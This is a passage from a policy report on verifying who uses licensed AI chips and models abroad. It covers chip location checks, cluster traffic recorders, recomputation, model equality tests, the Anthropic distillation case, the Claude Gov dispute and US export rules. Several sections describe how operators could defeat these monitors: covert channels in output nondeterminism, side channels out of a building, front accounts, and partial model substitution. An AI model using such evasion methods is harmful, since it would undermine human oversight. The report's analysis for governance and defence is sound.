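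A chip's signed, timed reply to a landmark reveals little beyond its rough location. Fleet Intelligence also collects power use and configuration, from which a US agency could infer when a foreign ministry's computers were busy. A partner government could reasonably accept the timed replies and refuse to share the power and configuration data.

Cost is a weaker objection. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* mentions possible new compliance costs for Nvidia, but these would probably be small compared with the price of the chips.

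### Inferring the workload from electricity and chip activity

Once the licensor knows where the chips are, it may want to know what they are doing, and electricity use is the easiest thing to measure. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready for coarse detection and adds that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. A host state can't easily forge an image taken by another country's satellite, but it can put machines underground or in a factory that is already hot.

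Electricity use is weak evidence of what the chips are being used for. Ansari notes that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study shows how often such a test would raise a false alarm. Small diversions are also hard to detect. The earlier site, with 5,000 servers of eight chips each, draws 60 megawatts when fully busy, assuming 1.5 kilowatts per chip. If a security service used 100 of those servers, they would draw 1.2 megawatts, or 2% of the total, and a warm afternoon could change the cooling load by that much.

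If the operator cooperates, more detailed measurements identify workloads more accurately. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on data such as power use, network traffic and processor activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator that disguises its work. Detecting training also matters less here, because an intelligence service can use a finished model without training anything.

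A chip could count its own operations. The H100 already has counters for this, but they were meant for finding faults, and software on the machine can access them. Ansari found no working prototype of a tamper-resistant version. He cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

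### Recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster

A more ambitious approach is to record all the traffic between a cluster and the outside world. Neither side will trust the other's recorder, because the operator could build one that skips some of the traffic and the licensor could build one that secretly copies customers' data. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed a device that contains processors from both sides and lets each side monitor the other's processors (*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026).

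The device sits on every cable that connects the cluster to the outside world, usually inside the data centre, at a point where incoming messages have already been decrypted. It first removes places where the operator could hide information. The sender can fill in some fields of each packet's header freely, so the device overwrites those fields with random numbers. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side can choose the result alone. The device also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message.

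The device then hashes the contents and sends only the hash to the licensor. An optical splitter, a simple component that divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the licensor. The operator can therefore confirm that only hashes leave, but cannot change them. The operator keeps the full text of the traffic.

Months later, the licensor can pick hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching text to a secure facility. The facility runs the same prompts through the same model and checks that the result produces the same hash. The licensor never sees the text. If the host state orders the operator to falsify past records, the new text won't match the hash already stored abroad.

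The licensor can check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If the operator has misreported 0.1% of its records, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Server inspections use the same calculation, and in both cases it works only if the licensor chooses the sample.

Storing the traffic is cheap. Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 *tokens* (words or parts of words) per second, stored in a wasteful format that takes 200 bytes per token. This produces 40 gigabytes per second, or about 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives to hold a year of traffic would cost roughly €22.5 million, which they estimate is under 1% of the cost of such a data centre. A more efficient format could make the data far smaller.

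Hashes of very short messages would leak information. If each hash covered a single token, the licensor could compute the hashes of all 200,000 or so tokens a model might produce and see which one matched. The researchers suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing longer stretches of traffic.

### Running the declared work again

Recomputation is hard because the same prompt doesn't always give the same answer. AI chips may add long lists of numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding and occasionally the next word. The checker has to tolerate small differences, and an operator can hide messages in them.

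Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leftover capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips running at full speed, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. A list of 10,000 names would take a fraction of a second. These figures assume the worst case, in which the operator controls every answer the cluster gives.

The gap could shrink a lot. With the same hardware, software and grouping of requests, many systems can already reproduce their answers exactly. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published software for this in April 2026, supposedly with little loss of speed. If exact reproduction became normal, an operator would have to use much slower channels. For instance, it could fake hardware failures and choose when each answer breaks off. At realistic failure rates, this would carry about 1,000 bits a day, or roughly one sentence.

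Recomputation can also support what Scher and Thiergart call *compute accounting*. The operator declares all its work, the licensor re-runs a sample, and the two sides check whether the declared work accounts for all the available chip time. Suppose the site has 40,000 chips and a month has 720 hours, giving 28.8 million chip-hours. If verified work accounts for 27.4 million, the remaining 1.4 million would be enough to run almost 2,000 chips all month. Those chips may have been idle or under repair, but the licensor can't tell unless it knows quite precisely how efficiently the declared work ran. A security service's use of 800 chips could easily fall within that uncertainty.

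### What the traffic recorder would miss

Cankaya and colleagues' device covers only the cluster it is attached to, and they leave undeclared clusters out of scope. An operator could therefore let the licensor record one hall and do its secret work in another.

Secret work could run even in Hall A. The device is meant to stop its results from leaving through the recorded cables, but an intelligence officer could read them on a screen inside the building or carry them out on a disk. The researchers also mention radio signals, power lines and heat as possible ways out, and they assume that someone monitors the whole site for other connections. The design therefore removes the need for a trusted processor, but it still requires a building that the operator can't secretly modify, and a state that owns the building and employs the guards can add a cable.

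The recorder also can't show who is asking. If an intelligence service sends its questions through an ordinary customer account, the traffic record is still accurate and the recomputed answers still match, so every check passes.

Many security forces would refuse such a device because the operator would have to store every prompt and deliver selected ones to a facility that the licensor also trusts. A US company could propose this for a classified network at home, but the agency would have to hand over classified material. The device seems more plausible at a commercial site abroad, where the operator wants more chips and foreign staff are already present.

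### Combining several layers

Other researchers have tried to combine several methods to make up for the weaknesses of each. In 2025, Baker and colleagues proposed six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors for things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Their taps would intercept data passing between chips, while the 2026 device records only what crosses the cluster's boundary. Taps between chips could reveal secret work whose results never leave the building, but someone would have to install and protect them throughout the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues see the two kinds of tap as complementary.

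Scher and Thiergart had earlier suggested limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough for answering questions but too slow for joining a large training run. This might help enforce a treaty on training, but by design it does not restrict the use of finished models.

| Method | How far it has got | Physical conditions it needs |
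|---|---|---|
| Response-time location | Demonstrated on H100 chips | Keys that stay in the chips, and landmarks outside the host state's control |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | In use on more than 100,000 GPUs | An online machine whose readings the operator can't falsify |
| Power and heat readings | Ready for coarse detection | Honest meters on site, but no access for satellite images |
| Workload classification | Works with cooperative operators | Detailed readings from inside the data centre |
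| Tamper-resistant counters in chips | No working prototype | New chips that resist their owner |
| Recording traffic at the boundary | Design and partial simulation, using parts already on sale | Constant monitoring of the building and every cable |
| Taps between chips | Proposed, with analysis methods still unsolved | Protected devices throughout the cluster |
| Recomputing declared work | Exact repeats possible under fixed conditions | Complete logs and a facility both sides trust |

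Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip and device layers until substantial further research is done. They consider the layers that rely on people more readily available, but are uncertain how effective those layers would be.

They describe the six layers as largely independent, which makes combining them valuable. If three layers each miss a violation 20% of the time and their failures are unrelated, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if the taps, the power sensors and the sealed servers are in one building, and the same guards let the same technicians reach all of them, the chance that all three miss it could be close to 20%. A licensor facing security forces gains more from adding a landmark in another country, or the chip maker's sales records, than from installing a fourth device in the same building.

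## Evidence about who is using a model

A licensor may know where every chip is and what each one computed without knowing who used the model. To find out, it needs records showing who holds the account, who pays, where the requests come from and what they contain. Its access to these records depends mostly on who runs the machines that host the model.

### Three ways to host a model

When an analyst in a foreign ministry asks a model to translate a letter, and the developer runs the model on its own machines, the developer receives the letter, the account name, the time and the network address. It usually has payment details too. Software can score the request for signs of forbidden use before the model answers. The developer may not keep the text for long, because some business customers negotiate for immediate deletion. It also relies on the customer to give a true account name, though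 *know-your-customer checks*, which are inquiries into a customer's identity, ownership and purpose, may expose a false one.

Many companies sell their models through a larger cloud provider. When a ministry buys access this way, the provider signs the contract, sends the bill and knows how much storage and computing the ministry uses. The model company may receive little more than usage totals and a share of the revenue. The ministry's content is on the provider's machines, but the provider has normally promised not to read it.

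If the company gives the operator the model's weights, the only logs of users' prompts are those the operator chooses to keep on its own computers. This is true even if the company releases the decryption key only after attestation, because its key server handles requests for the key and never receives the prompts.

| Arrangement | Records that exist | Who keeps them | Who could order them altered or withheld |
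|---|---|---|---|
| Model company's own servers | Accounts, payments, network addresses, risk flags, and prompts and answers if retained | Model company | The company's home state |
| Partner's cloud | Contracts, bills, and storage and computing use; customer's content | Cloud provider; customer controls the content | The provider's home state, the state where the servers are, and the customer's state through the customer or local staff |
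| Weights handed to the operator | Whatever the operator chooses to log | Operator | The operator's state |

A foreign security service would struggle to change a log in California. It could more easily open an account in the name of a real company that has agreed to help.

### Fraudulent accounts at Anthropic

Anthropic can inspect requests on its own service. It does not offer Claude commercially to customers in China and has barred Chinese-controlled companies elsewhere. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of evading these restrictions with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, partly through resellers. The accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which the companies allegedly used for *distillation*, training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these exchanges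 to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

These totals average roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so an account of that size would not look suspicious by itself. Anthropic says the pattern across accounts revealed the activity, including large numbers of similar prompts aimed at the same few abilities. Anthropic also noticed shared payment methods and coordinated timing in DeepSeek's case.

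Anthropic identified the companies by comparing network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. It says it traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's activity with that company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies in the industry had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic claims "high confidence" in all three attributions.

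None of the three firms had replied publicly or answered requests for comment when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic has not published the logs, so outsiders cannot check the match. It also competes with the accused firms and campaigns for export controls, which it argues the findings support. But Anthropic and other companies held the records on their own machines, where the Chinese authorities could not easily edit them. A rival could have planted one misleading clue, but sustaining the deception would have taken millions of paid requests.

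Anthropic doesn't claim that a security service ordered the activity. It warns that foreign laboratories could pass the resulting abilities to armies and intelligence agencies, a transfer Anthropic would not see.

A security service that wanted answers rather than training data would be much harder to spot. Ten analysts who each sent 20 requests on 250 working days would produce 50,000 exchanges a year, a third as many as the smallest campaign Anthropic reported. They would ask about different documents and problems, so their prompts would lack the repetition that exposed the distillers. Unless the prompts revealed a forbidden purpose, the company would have to notice something wrong with the account.

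### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's experience with Unit 8200, Israel's military signals-intelligence unit, shows how much a cloud provider can learn without reading a customer's files. In May 2025, Microsoft announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service (Microsoft, 2025). The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other providers' clouds.

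On 6 August The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store intercepted phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The newspaper described millions of calls a day, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). Leaked Microsoft documents also mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, but it was unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, announced a second review on 15 August, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

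In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the reviewers had relied on the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. The reviewers had not opened any of the ministry's content, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. The records supported parts of The Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled certain ministry subscriptions, including some for cloud storage and AI services. Access Now complains in *Microsoft come clean about your ties to the Israeli military* that the company never disclosed which services it had suspended and which remained active.

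Business records can reveal a lot about a customer this large. At about one megabyte per minute of recorded speech, 11,500 terabytes would hold roughly 190 million hours. Few customers need that much storage, and charges for transcribing or translating speech would suggest what was in the files. But a bill can't show whose calls were recorded, whether a court had approved the interception, or what officers did with the results.

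Microsoft presumably had many of the same records in May, when it found nothing wrong. In August, unlike in May, journalists' sources had told it where to look. Smith thanked The Guardian and said some of the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. A licensor that relies on bills and emails may therefore need a whistleblower before it can interpret them.

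The tip may have come too late to stop the use. According to GeekWire, The Guardian cited sources familiar with the transfer who said the unit moved the data in early August and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to The Guardian. If the report is right, the unit moved the data several weeks before Microsoft disabled anything.

Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026). Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* states that the findings had not changed since September. The company had given the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, but the summary doesn't include the ministry's answer. Microsoft promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts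 and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously.

Microsoft also promised to review how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. An employee with an Israeli clearance might know what a military customer was doing but be forbidden by law to tell headquarters. Microsoft hasn't said that this happened. However, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that the head of Microsoft's Israeli office left in May 2026 after an internal investigation into the office's work for the ministry. According to The Decoder's summary, Microsoft was asking whether the office had been open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems.

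The ministry reportedly wants to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026, having already moved much of its cloud work to Amazon and Google. In November, *Wir sind alle Komplizen*, a comment piece in the German newspaper taz, described a new Guardian report, again based on leaked documents, that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon facial-recognition service.

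### Claude on US military networks

Anthropic could see even less of its US military customer than Microsoft could see of Unit 8200. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the US defence department (now calling itself the Department of War). The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, includes among the undisputed facts that the department has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, on Anthropic's partners' platforms since March 2025.

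On its commercial service, Anthropic can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a more limited monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The department's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those two prohibitions and couldn't directly see how the department used the model.

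The risk scores could be useful evidence, but the officers who run the network hold them, and the licensor doesn't. An inspector general or a congressional committee with the right clearances could ask for them, and would be less dependent on the department than those officers are. Even then, a score would only help identify prompts worth reading, and wouldn't establish whether an officer had acted on the answer.

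Anthropic might also have heard about operations in conversation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government gave judges evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach Claude's terms. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that the company had never objected to particular military operations. The two sides may have understood the same exchange differently. Either way, Anthropic could not have learned about the operation by monitoring Claude Gov.

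### The government's case against vendor limits

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the US defence department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said other suppliers would never have a veto over the department, and gave Anthropic three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government can use to keep a supplier out of defence contracts.

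Much of the government's case is about authority. According to MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, argued that the armed forces needed full access to any model built into their sensitive systems, and that a technology company should have no operational control over them. Unlike a supplier, a government answers to voters and courts for how it fights. Officials also worried that people could die if a model refused a request during an operation.

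The fear of a refusal is reasonable, but it is a better argument against refusals trained into a model than against a contract clause, which can't interrupt a mission by itself. The evidence for that fear was also rather weak. The government repeatedly cited Claude's refusal of some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency. The agency was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

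The government had also claimed that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after deployment, but it dropped the claim in court. Anthropic's lack of access to the deployed model helped its legal case because it ruled out sabotage, but it also kept Anthropic from checking whether the department was obeying the two bans. Live access would let a supplier check, but would revive the government's worry about outside interference. Sending read-only copies of the risk scores to a cleared auditor might satisfy both sides better, provided the department could not choose which scores to send.

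The courts have reached different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the designation under one procurement law was invalid. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 supply-chain law. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent, according to Steptoe.

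In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a supporting brief in which 17 former officials warned that companies would stop building safeguards if the department could punish them for ones it disliked. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse.

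### OpenAI's agreement with the department

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department of War on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three forbidden uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions about people. But the contract lets the department use the models for all lawful purposes, within limits that mostly refer to existing law and policy.

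OpenAI expected to be able to check more than Anthropic could. It said that it would provide the models only through the cloud, run its own safety software, including *classifiers* (programs that flag or block certain requests), and keep cleared employees involved. OpenAI claimed that these measures would let it verify independently that the department respected the three limits. If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI can see much more of how the department uses its models than Anthropic could, because it controls the monitoring software.

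A classifier has to judge a request from its text. Suppose an officer uploads a list of phone numbers and asks which people were in contact with each other. The request looks the same whether the numbers belong to foreign soldiers or American protesters. OpenAI employees with security clearances could ask whose numbers they are, but they would have to rely on the officer's answer and might not be allowed to repeat it to colleagues without clearances.

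In early March OpenAI announced additional wording that barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use the service without another contract change. OpenAI can enforce part of this by refusing accounts to those agencies, but it can't easily tell whether an officer elsewhere in the department passes an answer to one of them.

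### Testing which model is answering

A licensor can test which model is behind an interface by sending it questions. It may want to know whether an operator is serving the approved version, or whether an unfamiliar website is using its model without permission. One answer is rarely enough, because models choose their words partly at random. The licensor therefore collects many answers from the interface and many from a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same model.

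Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing*. It needs a way to score how similar two answers are, such as counting the positions where they have the same character. The tester then calculates

difference = average similarity within the interface's answers + average similarity within the trusted copy's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

If the same model produced both sets, the result should be close to zero. For example, if the question is "name a fruit", two answers could score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the trusted copy returns "apple" 70% of the time and "pear" 30%, while the interface returns each half the time, two answers from the trusted copy match 58% of the time. Two from the interface match 50% of the time, as do one from each. The result is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08.

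With only a few answers, chance could produce a difference of 0.08. To allow for this, the tester can mix the two sets of answers, split them at random thousands of times and recalculate the difference for each split. If the observed difference is larger than 95% of the random ones, the tester concludes that the models differ. This rule gives a false alarm about 5% of the time when the models are the same. Using many different questions makes real differences easier to detect.

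Gao and colleagues tried their test on altered models, such as compressed or retrained ones. With an average of ten answers per question, it detected the median alteration 77.4% of the time. Repeating the test three times with fresh answers, and reporting an alteration if the model failed any of the three, would cut the chance of missing that alteration from about 23% to about 1%. But it would also raise the chance of falsely accusing an honest operator from 5% to about 14%.

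The researchers also tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. At a 5% false-alarm rate, chance would account for only one or two of these. A service may compress a model to save money or adjust its settings, so the differences don't prove dishonesty.

Other methods try to identify an unknown model. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) sends carefully chosen questions and compares the replies with those of known models. It distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after as few as eight questions. That figure applies to models already in its reference set, which would not include a security service's private model.

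These tests become much weaker if the operator tries to defeat them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on text struggle when an operator makes subtle changes or sends only some requests to a substitute model. By the formula above, if a fraction *q* of the answers come from the substitute, the difference shrinks to *q*² of its full size. Replacing one answer in ten would reduce the 0.08 in the fruit example to 0.0008, which a tester would need far more answers to detect. Cai and colleagues got better results from the probabilities a model assigns to each word, but many interfaces don't reveal them.

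Even a perfect test would identify only the model. The tester asks the questions, so the answers contain no information about the interface's other customers. They also don't identify the host, because the same weights give essentially the same range of answers in Virginia, Abu Dhabi or Shanghai.

A model company can learn a little more by combining the test with its own logs. Suppose it finds an unknown website that appears to be serving its model, and sends the site a sentence that nobody else is likely to write. If the sentence appears in the company's logs, the site is passing requests to the official service, and the company can see which account the site uses. If it doesn't, the site may be running a copy of the weights or going through a partner's cloud whose logs the company can't search. The company still wouldn't know who the site's customers were. It couldn't send the sentence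 on a classified network unless the security forces gave it an account.

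## Licence conditions and what enforces them

Most of the checks described so far need the operator's cooperation, which a licensor usually obtains by making it a condition of a licence or contract. The condition has little effect unless the operator is penalised for breaking it. If the operator answers to security forces, the licensor also has to consider whether those forces could block the penalty, or might accept it to get what they want.

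### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

For years, Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced US chips could rent them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network fell outside the export rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, ended much of that access.

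An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if the exporter has "knowledge" that the data centre provides, or will provide, a significant volume of computing power to or for a restricted company. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that this is highly probable. Restricted status depends on the ultimate-parent test, so it covers Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries. BIS exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, if the exporter reports it.

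The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US export rules' measure of computing power. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s, or about 95 eight-chip servers, exceed the threshold. Only 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips would exceed it. The 758 H100s draw slightly less electricity than the 100 diverted servers in the earlier example, so a licensor couldn't reliably detect a breach of this size with a power meter and would need to see customer records.

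BIS adds up the computing power at *linked data centres*, which share resources and workloads. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Thailand. Neither site reaches the threshold alone, but together they provide about 14.2 million TPP. The rule applies if a digital network links the two sites in this way, but apparently not if the operator runs them separately. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider whether to keep restricted customers' computing separate.

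The words "to or for" extend the rule beyond the data centre's direct customers. According to BIS's explanation, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule covers cases where a customer from an unrestricted country trains AI models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A Singapore start-up with no Chinese shareholders could therefore bring the data centre it uses under the rule by training a model for a Chinese company, and the operator would have trouble finding out.

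The rule is better suited to stopping a Chinese company from training large models than to stopping an intelligence service from running a finished one. A service that rented 50 servers through a front company would have 400 H100s and stay well below the threshold. Other US rules restrict exports for military and intelligence use in China, but they also depend on someone finding out who the user is. National Law Review points out that the November rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them haven't been exported.

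### When an operator will not name its customers

An exporter that wants to show it lacked knowledge must obtain details of the data centre's know-your-customer checks. Those checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly.

Law firms describe the consequence of a refusal differently. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) states that suppliers are presumed to know of a prohibited use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) calls the refusal a warning sign, and another article in National Law Review (2026) calls it a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead.

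Under Note 3 to the new section, "declining or being unable" to provide enough information is a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" unless the exporter resolves it before proceeding. The exporter can try to do so with other evidence, such as an independent audit of the operator's customers, or it can apply for a licence. If it ships without doing either, BIS can presume that it knew.

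This is stricter than the Affiliates Rule, under which an unknown shareholding is a red flag only if the exporter already knows that a listed party owns some of the company. It also covers operators whose governments forbid them to identify customers. Such an operator is "unable" to answer, so the licensor doesn't have to work out whether it is obeying the law or concealing a military customer.

But the presumption doesn't address false answers. Like the manager with the annual questionnaire, an operator under a secret order would expose itself by refusing to answer, whereas a plausible customer list that includes one front company may raise no red flag. The supplier wants the sale, so it has little reason to press for more, although it risks a civil penalty of up to twice the transaction's value if BIS later establishes that it had reason to know the truth.

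### Duties after delivery

The rule still applies after the chips arrive. If a data centre later starts providing more than the threshold to restricted companies, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, which needs a licence. Whoever has the chips must get that licence, even an operator that had no part in importing them, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Exporters that ship without a licence must warn the recipient about this requirement.

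Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would apply to future chips, since BIS can't easily take back chips that are already abroad.

BIS's legal authority is also uncertain. BIS supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it, and WilmerHale doubts that existing law authorises every part of the rule. BIS also maintains that an older control has always required a licence when a restricted company has remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. If Megaspeed's suppliers knew that Chinese companies would use most of its computing power, BIS could use these claims to argue that the suppliers broke the law,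 even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

Another part of the rule may matter more for future buyers like Megaspeed. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, so BIS can ask questions before the chips leave. Buyers with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports that name the parties, their ultimate parents and any further end users, and state the number of chips.

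BIS also warns that it will consider import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion. This gives host states a reason to help, but a weaker one than the threat to delist Chinese companies created, because BIS has set no deadline or fixed penalty.

### Approval of the UAE's armed forces

In July 2026, the US government took almost the opposite approach with the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* lets UAE government agencies, expressly including the defence ministry and armed forces, receive advanced chips without a licence. It doesn't cover state-owned companies or the agencies' contractors. BIS separately approved G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight US companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

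The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. To keep it, they must become US companies by then or apply again. The rule doesn't define what becoming a US company involves. G42 could perhaps qualify by moving its headquarters to Texas, even if the UAE's national security adviser stayed on as chairman and still controlled it.

Under this rule, the US government trusts the UAE's security forces with the chips and tries to control who gets them next. A shipment is licence-free only if the final recipient and all end users are approved, so the armed forces can't simply pass the chips to an unapproved company. It is less clear whether a tenant who only rents computing time counts as an end user. The rule sets no conditions on what the armed forces themselves compute. This is a reasonable choice if the US government sees them as an ally's forces and worries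 mainly about China. But a company whose terms forbid mass surveillance would have to enforce that ban itself.

The November rule kept this arrangement but limited it. According to Holland & Knight, the rule requires a licence for the UAE but exempts transactions that involve only preapproved entities. However, BIS had stated in July that its approvals do not override part 744 of the export regulations, where it later put the new control on data centres. G42 would therefore need a licence, despite its approval, to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. So would a UAE ministry, or Microsoft at its UAE data centres. The threshold is less than 1% of the combined processing performance of the 35,000 chips that the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy in 2025.

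The new questions about customers could also cause trouble for approved buyers. On its face, Note 3 applies to any foreign data centre. A defence ministry may refuse to say who uses its machines, which would leave its supplier with a red flag to resolve even though BIS has approved the ministry by name. The ministry would probably reply that it has no outside customers, and the supplier could do little to check this.

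### What enforces a condition

These rules and most private contracts rely on a few kinds of enforcement, which a host state can obstruct to different degrees.

| What enforces the condition | Who controls it | What the host state's security forces could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's promise | Operator | Order the operator to break it and lie |
| The host state's courts | Host state | Keep evidence secret or put pressure on judges |
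| Arbitration abroad | Neutral arbitrators | Withhold evidence, or have the state pay the penalty |
| Future chips, parts and updates | Licensor | Keep using what has already arrived |
| Model weights kept abroad | Licensor | Get answers through a customer's account |
| Power to suspend a service from abroad | Licensor | Copy data and results before the suspension |

### The operator's word and the H200 rule

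China's purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip depend partly on the buyer's assurances. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case. A maker can sell China at most half as much of a product as it sells to US customers. BIS also requires an independent test of the chips in the United States. The Chinese buyer must have compliance procedures, including customer screening meant to prevent unauthorised remote access.

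Beijing can't easily alter the maker's US sales figures or the result of a US laboratory test, so those two conditions would hold even under an order from Chinese security forces. They limit how many chips China gets and confirm what the chips can do, but only the screening deals with who uses them. If a military intelligence unit wanted time on the chips, it could order the buyer to open an account under a false name, and an employee who told Nvidia could go to prison. The same screening might work well against an unauthorised reseller with no government connections.

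### Courts at home and abroad

A licensor can usually sue an operator that breaks a contract. If the host state's courts must hear the case, the result depends on how independent they are and what evidence they can see. A Chinese judge is unlikely to examine an intelligence operation against the agency's wishes. US judges are more independent, as Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic showed, but the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a lawsuit.

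When Microsoft invested in G42 in April 2024, it arranged a way to enforce its conditions without relying on the UAE's legal system. The two companies signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement after consulting the US and UAE governments, but have not published its full text. Microsoft's Brad Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that G42 had to check who was using Microsoft's technology and keep Chinese companies from training models with it. If G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London and could try to seize G42's assets in many other countries.

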